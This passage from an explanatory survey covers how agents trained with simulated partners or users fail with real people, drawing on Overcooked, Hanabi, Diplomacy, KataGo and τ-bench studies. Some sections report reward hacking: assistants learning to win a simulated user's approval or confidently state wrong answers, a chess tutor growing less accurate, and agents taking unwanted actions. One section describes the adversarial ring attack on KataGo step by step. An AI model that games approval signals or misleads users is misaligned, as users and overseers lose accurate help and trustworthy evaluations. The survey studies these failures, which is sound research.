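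World models still tend to overestimate how often a policy succeeds. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested how well they predict the success rates of four robot policies. By its fitted line, the baseline model would predict an 18% success rate for a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time, because it generated successful endings for failed grasps. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, it would predict 91%. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. A survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), recommends testing these models while a policy is being optimized against them, since a model can look accurate until then.

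### How far the lesson carries over to people

Aljalbout and colleagues also include simulated people in their list of causes. Simulators usually represent a person as a simple agent with set movements and basic reactions, and a policy may exploit wrong assumptions about how that agent behaves. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step aside, a delivery robot may learn to drive straight at them. If real pedestrians mostly step aside too, the robot's delivery times would look excellent and its records would contain no failures.

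Unlike a floor's friction, people's behavior can change in response to a robot. Pedestrians who have had to jump out of its way may take another street, or they may learn that it always brakes and start walking in front of it. Retraining on recent data works less well if people have changed again by the time the new policy is running. Adaptation can also violate an assumption in the proof for domain randomization, which is that the real world is one of the simulators and follows the same rules throughout the run. The designer would have to simulate how people change as well as how they differ. The proof also assumes that the agent can recover from every situation, but somebody who has stopped using an assistant may not come back.

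Feedback is also slower and less clear when an agent's model is of a person. Each of Kadian and colleagues' real trials took about six minutes, and the robot either reached its goal or didn't. An assistant that misunderstands what someone wants may complete the wrong task perfectly, and the person may not notice for months. This also affects remedies such as the unreliability score in *HaWMPO*, which depends on recordings of what really happened. Nobody can record a person's goal, only their behavior.

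On the other hand, people can correct a robot's mistakes, as the Minecraft builders corrected their assistant's, and a slippery floor can't.

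## Self-play agents with human teammates and with hostile opponents

Some designers avoid modeling people altogether. In self-play, an agent trains by playing with or against copies of itself, so its model of the other player is a copy of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, although none of those people play like the programs. It also tends to produce poor teammates, because a wrong model of the other player does more harm in a cooperative game than in a competitive one.

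### Mistakes by opponents and mistakes by partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium policy for such a game guarantees the agent at least a fixed average score, called the value of the game, against any opponent. A perfect opponent can hold the agent to that score, and a weaker one may let it score more. This minimax guarantee requires no model of the opponent.

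An agent has no such protection in a cooperative game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) gives an example in which an agent moves first and assumes that the other player will reply perfectly. The tables below use the paper's payoffs of 3, 7, 8 and 1 and add the rest. The first table shows the agent's points in a competitive game, where the opponent wants the agent to score low.

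| Agent's move | Opponent replies well | Opponent makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 9 |
| Right | 3 | 7 |

The agent moves right, expecting 3, and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the second game, both players receive the points shown.

| Agent's move | Partner replies well | Partner makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 1 |
| Right | 5 | 4 |

Now the agent moves left, expecting 8, and gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake. Moving right would be better with a partner who makes this mistake more than half the time, but an agent trained only with perfect partners never learns that. It could guarantee itself 4 by always moving right. In tasks that need two people, the agent may not be able to guarantee itself more than 0, because a partner who does nothing can prevent any success.

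The minimax guarantee is also limited to exact equilibrium policies in two-player zero-sum games, and nobody can compute such a policy for a game as large as Go. Even an exact equilibrium policy may win less than it could against a weak opponent.

### Self-play in a shared kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They have 400 steps to serve as many soups as possible. In some of the five kitchens, the cooks get in each other's way. In one, called Forced Coordination, a wall separates them, so neither can make and serve soup alone.

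For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained an imitation model on each half of the recordings. They used one model as the training partner for a "human-aware" agent and the other in place of a person in tests. They compared the human-aware agent with one trained by self-play and one trained in a small population of agents.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners like themselves, but when paired with the simulated person, they struggled to match an agent that just imitated people. The human-aware agent did much better, although it was trained with a different human model from the one used in the test.

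Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and had each play all five kitchens with one type of agent. Teams with the human-aware agent scored significantly higher overall than teams with either of the other agents. They scored higher in three kitchens, and in the other two they scored about the same as teams with the better of the other agents. In some kitchens they also outscored pairs of people.

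The agents trained without human data failed in simple ways. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. While its human partner filled the bottom pot, it stood waiting for them to take soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where cooks can walk around in either direction, the agents usually acted as if everyone would go the same way, so they kept walking into people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and more readily followed the person's route.

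People adapted to these habits, for example by learning to keep out of an agent's usual path. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, where the imitation model couldn't adapt. The team's score also understates an agent's faults, because the person makes up for some of them.

The result depends partly on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games from the analysis, including broken recordings and games in which people, apparently trying to see what would make the agent fail, mostly watched it or got in its way. With the uncooperative players' games included, the human-aware agent still did significantly better than the population agent, but its advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

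Training with a human model also caused problems. When the human model was competent, agents trained with it from the start often learned to let it do all the work. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the human model. They also tried a planner that computed nearly optimal moves for a given human model. It did well when it had the exact model of its partner. When it planned with one imitation model and played with the other, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, although both models came from the same set of recordings. This happened partly because the researchers had removed randomness from both players' moves to save computing time.

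### Private conventions

A clash between two agents' private codes is harder to notice than a collision between two cooks. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) starts with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Matching on any of the first nine levers earns 1 point, matching on the tenth earns 0.9, and choosing different levers earns nothing.

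An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and always scores 1 with its copy. Two agents trained separately have only a one-in-nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so they average 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that stands out, and two players who both see this will choose it and score 0.9. Self-play never settles on the tenth lever because an agent and its copy score higher with any of the other nine.

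This game meets the definition of an adversarial failure. Suppose the agent's human partner always picks the lever that stands out. An agent that starts on that lever scores 0.9 both in training and with this person. More training moves it to one of the other levers, which raises its modeled value to 1 and lowers its true value to 0.

Other-play changes what the agent trains for. The designer lists the symmetries of the game, meaning the ways of relabeling it that change nothing that matters. In each training game, the partner is still a copy of the agent, but one that sees the game under a random relabeling. If π is the agent's policy and φ a relabeling drawn from the set Φ of all symmetries, then other-play maximizes

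average over φ in Φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the shared score. A private agreement on lever 4 becomes useless, because the partner's lever 4 may be the agent's lever 7. The lever that pays 0.9 looks the same under every relabeling, so the agent learns to choose it.

Hu and colleagues applied this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colors and numbers. Three wrong plays end the game. Swapping the colors doesn't change the game, so these swaps are the symmetries. The table shows average scores for pairs of agents. The extra task in the last two rows trains an agent to predict which of its cards are playable.

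| Training | With the partner it trained with | With a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.1 | 22.1 |

An agent can score 24 with one partner and 2.5 with another because the partners interpret its hints differently. In one pair of self-play agents, the first used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", while the second read it as "play your second card".

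Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.8 points with the other-play agent and 9.2 with the self-play agent. Three wrong plays ended 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues had picked the self-play agent that cooperated best with separately trained versions of itself, averaging 21 points with them. Agents that differ only in their random starting point are evidently far more like each other than they are like people. High scores between such agents are a useful minimum requirement, but they can greatly overstate how well an agent will do with people.

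Other-play also depends on the designer knowing the game's symmetries. Swapping colors doesn't change a convention based on card position, such as giving a hint about the leftmost card because it is leftmost.

### Training with many partners

A designer who can't list the symmetries can train the agent with a wide range of partners instead. Strouse, McKee and colleagues did this with a method called fictitious co-play (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021). They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training. They then trained the final agent to score as well as possible across all 96 partners, which differed in habits because they came from separate runs and in skill because they came from different stages of training.

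The skill of the training partners mattered a great deal. With a partner that imitated people, the agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner that moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Human partners often stand around or make silly moves, which partners in ordinary self-play almost never do.

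Strouse and colleagues then had 114 paid participants each play 20 one-minute games with changing partners. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, a population agent or an agent trained with an imitation model of people. Participants also preferred the new agent to each of the others, though its advantage over the agent trained with the imitation model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

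The comparison doesn't prove that varied partners are better than human data in general, because the imitation model was built from half of just five recorded games per kitchen. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) show how much the quality of the human model can matter. In their tests with simulated people, agents trained with a simple imitation model did worse than self-play agents, but agents trained with a better human model did best of all. The better model started as a self-play agent and was then adjusted with the human recordings, so it needed the scarce data only to learn how people differ from good play.

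Yang and colleagues point out that training rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations where the model is wrong, a problem that also affects robots trained in learned simulators. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found another problem in Overcooked, where games played by imitation models of people didn't cover the range of ways that real players shared the work.

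### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

An agent can fail with a new partner because their plans clash, or because the partner leads it into a situation it has never seen. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations. They trained ten self-play agents for each kitchen and had them play with each other. Then they trained ten more, still only by self-play, but started many of the training games from positions that had come up when different agents played together. The table gives average scores.

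| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, unfamiliar partner | Added starting positions, unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The agents had no trouble with unfamiliar partners in the first two kitchens. In the other three, most of the performance loss disappeared once the agents had practiced from more positions, even though they had never trained with a stranger. Much of the loss therefore came from difficulty with unfamiliar situations rather than an inability to cooperate.

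Gessler and colleagues saw the same weakness when they played with the agents Carroll's group had put online. If a person left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, even though it still had everything it needed to make soup. People can create many more situations than ten similar agents can, so the added positions may help less with human teammates.

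The plans of separately trained agents do clash in other games. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each go to a different one of four goals. There are 24 equally good ways to divide up the goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 with separately trained ones. Fictitious co-play scored only 236 with such partners.

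Kang and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't cover enough of the possible ways to divide the goals. Their method penalizes each training partner for entering randomly chosen positions, which forces it to find another way to do the task. An agent trained with these partners scored 957 when paired with separately trained partners.

A home assistant will face new people and new rooms at once. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a set of partners in a stream of computer-generated kitchens, then trained the final agent with those partners in the same kind of kitchens. The agent also had to predict what would happen next, which requires some prediction of the partner's actions. They tested it with 73 paid participants in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored significantly higher than five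 other agents, four of which had trained in those two kitchens. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. Few attacks succeed without support from a neighbor, so players need help from people they are also trying to beat. With seven players, the minimax guarantee no longer applies.

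In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play to play Diplomacy without messages. DORA reached a superhuman level in a two-player variant. In the full game, its play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, and it did poorly among them. An order that makes sense to other copies of DORA may look like an attack to a neighbor who expects human habits.

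The search method piKL, which also produced the most lifelike Minecraft builders, keeps an agent close to those habits. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It starts with an imitation model τ that gives the probability of each order in human play. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected score, minus a penalty of λ times the policy's KL divergence from τ. For fixed behavior by the other players, the solution is

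π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score of order a. Suppose people choose a usual order 90% of the time and an odd one 10% of the time, and the search finds that the odd one scores 0.1 higher. With λ = 1, the agent chooses the odd order 11% of the time. With λ = 0.1 it does so 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. Jacob and colleagues found that piKL predicted human moves in Diplomacy as well as the imitation model did, and played much better.

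Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then built this penalty into self-play, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, ranked first and third by rating in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Self-play could therefore work among people once the copies had to behave somewhat like people. But the penalty protects an agent only where the imitation model is good. That model was trained on a large collection of human games, and few designers of assistants have comparable data.

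### Exploiting a modeled opponent

In a competitive game, a designer may want more than the minimax guarantee. Suppose an opponent's record in rock-paper-scissors suggests they play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An equilibrium policy, which plays each move a third of the time, breaks even on average against any opponent, including this one. The best response to the modeled opponent is always paper, which loses every round if the actual opponent always plays scissors.

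*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes a compromise called a restricted Nash response. It comes from solving a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play anything. With p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium policy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the solution in this example with p = 0.75 is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third.

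| Policy | Average score against the modeled opponent | Average score against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted Nash response, p = 0.75 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Best response | 0.25 | −1 |

The compromise keeps two thirds of the gain with one third of the risk. Johanson and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-player Texas Hold'em. Their restricted responses still won money from the modeled opponents and were much harder to exploit than best responses. The method lets the designer choose how much the agent can lose if the model is wrong, though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

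An agent can also estimate how rational the other player is during the game. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) presents Albatross, which trains to play with people at many levels of rationality, set by a parameter similar to β, and estimates each player's level from their moves. In a competitive snake game, it won more often than AlphaZero against weak opponents, because AlphaZero assumes perfect play. Against strong opponents, the two did about equally well. In Overcooked, small errors in the estimate hardly mattered, but greatly overestimating a partner's rationality lowered the team's score significantly. For example, Albatross may start another soup and leave the finished one for a partner who isn't paying attention, so it stays in the pot.

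### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

The best-known failure of a self-play agent happened in a zero-sum game, where the minimax guarantee might seem to rule it out. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

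Human amateurs can easily beat the attacking program, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring, which KataGo evaluates as safe until it is too late to save. Giving KataGo more time to search made the attack less successful but didn't stop it. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

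This doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, because KataGo's policy isn't an exact equilibrium. With perfect play and no draws, one color always wins, so an exact equilibrium policy would win at least half its games if the players alternated colors. KataGo is extremely good in positions that come up in self-play, but it almost never builds and attacks such rings there, so it has had little practice with them. The Overcooked agents that froze when a person put plates in odd places had a similar gap in their training. Their human teammates found that gap by accident, whereas Wang and colleagues' program played a great many games to find KataGo's.

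Defenses have helped only partly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three of them by training new attackers against each:

| Defense | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defended programs could beat the old attack, but all of them lost to new attacks, most of which were variations on the same ring. These results show that fixing the examples an attacker has already found may leave the underlying weakness in place. KataGo's training has continued since then, so the figures don't measure how vulnerable the current version is.

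### Lost points and deliberate attacks

Most failures with human teammates come from confusion. An agent waits at the wrong pot, blocks a corridor or misreads a hint, and the team loses points. The attacks on KataGo made a superhuman player lose nearly every game, but they required an opponent who was searching for a weakness. A teammate has no reason to search for one, although some of Carroll and colleagues' participants did so out of curiosity.

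It is harder to tell whether the confused teammates were harmful or just less useful than they could have been, because Carroll and colleagues, like Strouse and colleagues, compared partners with each other and not with a person cooking alone. In a narrow kitchen, a partner who keeps blocking the way could easily be worse than no partner. The comparison would be simple to add, since Carroll and colleagues had already estimated what one person could score alone, such as about 180 points in 1,200 steps in Counter Circuit, to decide which recordings to discard.

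These studies also did not test people with the same agent at several stages of its training, which would show whether more self-play makes an agent a worse partner. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their agents became more specialized as they trained, and the lever game shows how this could lower the score with people, but neither result measures how often that happens.

The games are also very short. Strouse and colleagues' games lasted a minute, and participants delivered about three soups in each, judging by their average bonus of $6.74 over 20 games at 10 cents a soup. Such short games can show which of several agents works best with someone who has just met it, and the larger studies have enough players to show this reliably, but the games give people little time to adapt. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked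 out a shared strategy. People playing with an agent tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to it, with no visible effect on the score. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, partly to see how well teams adapt during a game, but four minutes is still brief compared with months of living with a household robot.

A partner who adapts to an agent's faults can hide them as well as reduce the harm they do. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with two simulated robots carrying an object. If one has a weak joint, the other may compensate, so the weakness doesn't show in the result. Similarly, a person who steps aside for a stubborn cook hides the cook's stubbornness. Where people can't adapt, such rigid habits could be dangerous, according to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination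 Challenge* (2025).

Finally, all players in Overcooked share the goal of making soup, and this is built into the agent before the game starts, so the agent can mispredict where its partner will walk but not what its partner wants.

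## Language-model assistants trained on simulated users

Someone who asks a language model for help with a cover letter knows what the letter is for, but the model has to find out, so their conversation is an assistance game in text. To make assistants better at this, some developers now train them on whole conversations instead of single replies. This training takes far more conversations than the assistants could hold with real people, so a second language model usually simulates the user.

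### The user as the environment

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train an assistant with a simulated user. The simulated user gets a goal that the assistant can't see, such as writing a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and starts the conversation. The two models take turns until the user ends the conversation or has written five messages. Two other language models, which can see the goal, score the whole conversation. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant's replies in high-scoring conversations more likely.

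In any assistance game with a fixed human model, the simulated user becomes part of the transition rule. For a chat assistant, the simulated user supplies the entire rule, because the state is just the conversation so far and only the user's next message is uncertain. A robot simulator with an inaccurate model of people can still model gravity correctly, but a chat assistant's training environment contains little besides the user.

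The easiest simulator to build is an ordinary chat model told to act like a person. Developers have trained such models to be clear and helpful, and they tend to stay that way when they play users. Suh and colleagues point out that this makes the simulated user's responses nearly deterministic, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained with this simulator gets little practice handling that behavior.

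### Changing only the simulator

To measure how much this matters, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small, 3-billion-parameter assistant on different simulated users, keeping the judges, scoring rubric and training algorithm the same. All the simulators in the main comparison were based on one 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-players: a basic one, one whose conversations began with a real user's first message, and one with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. To make the fourth simulator, they fine-tuned the model to predict what real users wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

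The assistants were tested on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from WildChat conversations that were kept out of training. Each task has a checklist of about 11 requirements for a good reply. The table also shows results with real people.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant with real people |
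|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real first messages | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In the human study, 283 people each chose a writing task and worked on it for at least five turns with two anonymous assistants side by side. At each turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Training on the basic role-player made no detectable difference: people preferred that assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained assistant, and it beat the one trained on the basic role-player 57.3% of the time. Participants often described its writing as more personal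 and natural, though some found it too long.

This problem did not show up in the training scores. Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained on. The next table gives some of the judges' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on the basic role-player | Trained on the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
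| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, never used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training on the basic role-player raised the score by 20 points with that role-player and by 12 with the fine-tuned simulator, but people noticed no improvement. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator did as well with the role-player as the assistant trained on the role-player itself. In a related comparison, the advantage of training on the fine-tuned simulator grew as conversations with that simulator got longer, probably because each awkward message made the conversation less like those the other assistant had trained on.

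Suh and colleagues suggest that developers could use such cross-tests as a cheap substitute for human trials. Here the cross-test would have ranked the assistants correctly, but it would also have made training on the role-player look helpful. This is possibly because the cross-test used the same models as judges that had scored the training conversations, so the assistants may have learned to produce what those judges score highly. Such learning can't easily explain the differences between the assistants, because they all trained with the same judges.

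### Bigger simulators, and tasks with right answers

When Suh and colleagues replaced the persona role-player's underlying model with a newer, stronger chat model of 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistant's win rate on WildBench rose only from 61.3% to 63.3%, which is within the margin of error. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator did help, as assistants trained on versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. A larger model fine-tuned on real messages predicts people better, while a stronger chat model may only write more fluently.

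The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended tasks. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items in creative writing than the one trained on the basic role-player, and 10.2 points more in editing. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that these tasks usually have a correct answer, so success depends on problem-solving ability, which training on conversations hardly changed. The assistant's numerical accuracy and code correctness stayed about the same.

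This doesn't mean programmers are easy to simulate. WildBench asks for one reply at the end of an existing conversation, so it doesn't test what happens when a programmer keeps changing a vague request. The human study covered only writing and included only the simplest role-player, so people might have noticed some benefit from the persona version had it been included.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

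Many developers also use simulated users to test finished agents. In τ-bench, a popular benchmark, an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. It can look up and change records, it has to follow company policy, and a program checks its work at the end. A language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the same customers, with the same agent, across all 165 tasks.

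Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover behavior: communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. If a habit occurs at rate M in the simulator and H in people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, people were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of 48. People wrote short messages 29.0% of the time and GPT-4o 1.0%, for a score of 7. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings.

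Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Better chatbots were not reliably better at simulating customers.

The simulators mostly erred by being too easy to serve. A simulated customer may open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one only asks for help with a return. When the agent gets something wrong, real customers are more likely to blame it, while simulated ones often politely try another approach. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

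Newer chat models may be even easier to serve. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% with three frontier models as customers, compared with 63.6% with people. Zhou and colleagues measured the same rate with people, but the two papers name different agents. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, a better agent could explain part of the larger gap.

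Simulated customers also gave the agent better reviews than people did. GPT-5.1 rated it much more humanlike and gave higher scores for willingness to use it again. The benchmark's check is a poor measure of satisfaction, since people judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. A developer who trains on either signal would therefore be optimizing for something that customers only partly care about.

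Making the simulators more realistic was difficult. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some habits became more lifelike, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users also scored poorly. One of them, UserLM-8B, scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Suh and colleagues trained their successful simulator in a similar way, but their conversations were open-ended. On τ-bench, the customer has to follow detailed instructions, and Zhou and colleagues think the fine-tuned models are bad at following them.

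### Which customers the simulator resembles

An average over all users can hide large differences between them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks so that the agent's success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers in these tasks.

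The agent's average success rate was 50.6% with White Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate is based on only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

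The simulated customer therefore predicted the average almost exactly for speakers of Standard American English and overestimated it by about 11 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Even for the first group, the match was poor at individual levels of difficulty, with an average error of 11.7 points, compared with 20.3 for the second. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and a task that fails all five will often do better on the next try, so some of the error may be chance, but that can't explain why it was so much larger for the second group.

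The agent was not trained on simulated customers for this study, so the results don't show that such training causes the disparity. They do show that a developer who tests only with the simulated customer would miss the disparity. The choice of simulator alone can also change the result. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

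Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They attributed the failure mainly to the user, who had misunderstood the task or done only part of it, in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. An assistant could learn to catch such mistakes only if the users it trains with make them.

### Missing benefits and actual harm

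Most of this evidence points to benign failure. Training on the basic role-player left Suh and colleagues' assistant about as good as before, so the main loss was the improvement that the training scores had suggested. The inflated success rates on τ-bench are evaluation errors and harm nobody directly, but a company that believes its agent succeeds 80% of the time may supervise it less than if it believed the rate was 64%. None of these studies included people working without an assistant, so they can't rule out harm in the strict sense.

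In at least one case, training on a simulated user made an assistant worse by human judgment. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor trained first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. In each round of reinforcement learning, the tutor saw a mistake from a real game and wrote advice, a simulated student chose a new move, and the reward depended on how much better that move was. When GPT-5.4 played the student, competitive chess players who rated the tutor's advice found more serious factual errors after this training than before it.

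This looks like an adversarial failure, because more optimization made the advice less accurate. The reward depended only on the student's next move, so false advice didn't lower it if GPT-5.4 found a good move anyway. A tutor trained on a simulator that had learned from real players' records got the best ratings. However, its reward also penalized wrong descriptions of the board, so the more lifelike student may not be the only reason for the better ratings. The raters were experts reading the advice, and the study didn't measure whether learners played worse after following it.

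*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns of a more general way for this to happen. Simulated users often agree with an assistant's mistakes, so reinforcement learning can train the assistant to win the simulator's approval instead of completing the task. An assistant might learn to state a wrong answer confidently because its simulated users never check. Suh and colleagues' human study found no sign that training on the role-player had made their assistant worse overall, but it measured only which replies people preferred.

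### Training on more difficult users

Some developers now vary their simulated users, much as robot designers use domain randomization. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find personas, such as a distracted commuter or a customer who worries about privacy, that behave like recorded people and are about as varied. In a blind test, people judged these simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as they did real users, compared with 46.5% for the default simulator.

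The same study fine-tuned one agent on successful conversations with the default simulator, and another on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 29.5% of tasks and the second 36.4%. With roughly 120 chats per agent, a difference of 7 percentage points could easily be chance. The first agent took unwanted actions in 18.6% of chats and the second in 10.2%. This difference is more encouraging, and it matters more for harm because an unwanted action may cancel the wrong order. The study didn't test the agent before fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether training on the default simulator helped or hurt.

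Making simulated users more difficult doesn't guarantee a better assistant. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted random sentences from a simulated customer's messages before the messages reached the agent. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter agent completed shop tasks from a newer version of τ-bench.

| Messages during training | Test with complete messages | Test with about 40% of sentences missing |
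|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| About 40% of sentences missing | 47.1% | 39.2% |

Training on ideal customers still helped the agent with difficult ones, and training on difficult customers worked no better, even when the agent faced difficult customers. Telling the agent to ask more questions didn't help either. Bao and colleagues got better results by having the agent write down, before each action, what the task needs and what is still missing. Training then compares what the agent did in similar situations. On a set of booking tasks, this method raised a smaller agent's success rate with incomplete messages from 72.0% to 76.8%. All of these customers were simulated, and their messages were made incomplete by random deletion, which is a crude model of people, who tend to leave out what seems obvious to them.

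Phan and colleagues trained a simulator on real conversations and on people's own reports of what they were thinking. It also learned 13 difficult user habits, such as changing the requirements partway through or refusing to clarify a request. Agents trained on this simulator were compared with agents trained on GPT-5.5, using nine simulators that neither group had trained on. The first group did better with all nine, scoring 29.5 on average against 26.1. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that success with unfamiliar simulators is a good sign for performance with people, but Phan and colleagues did not test these agents with people.

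### A simulator that worked

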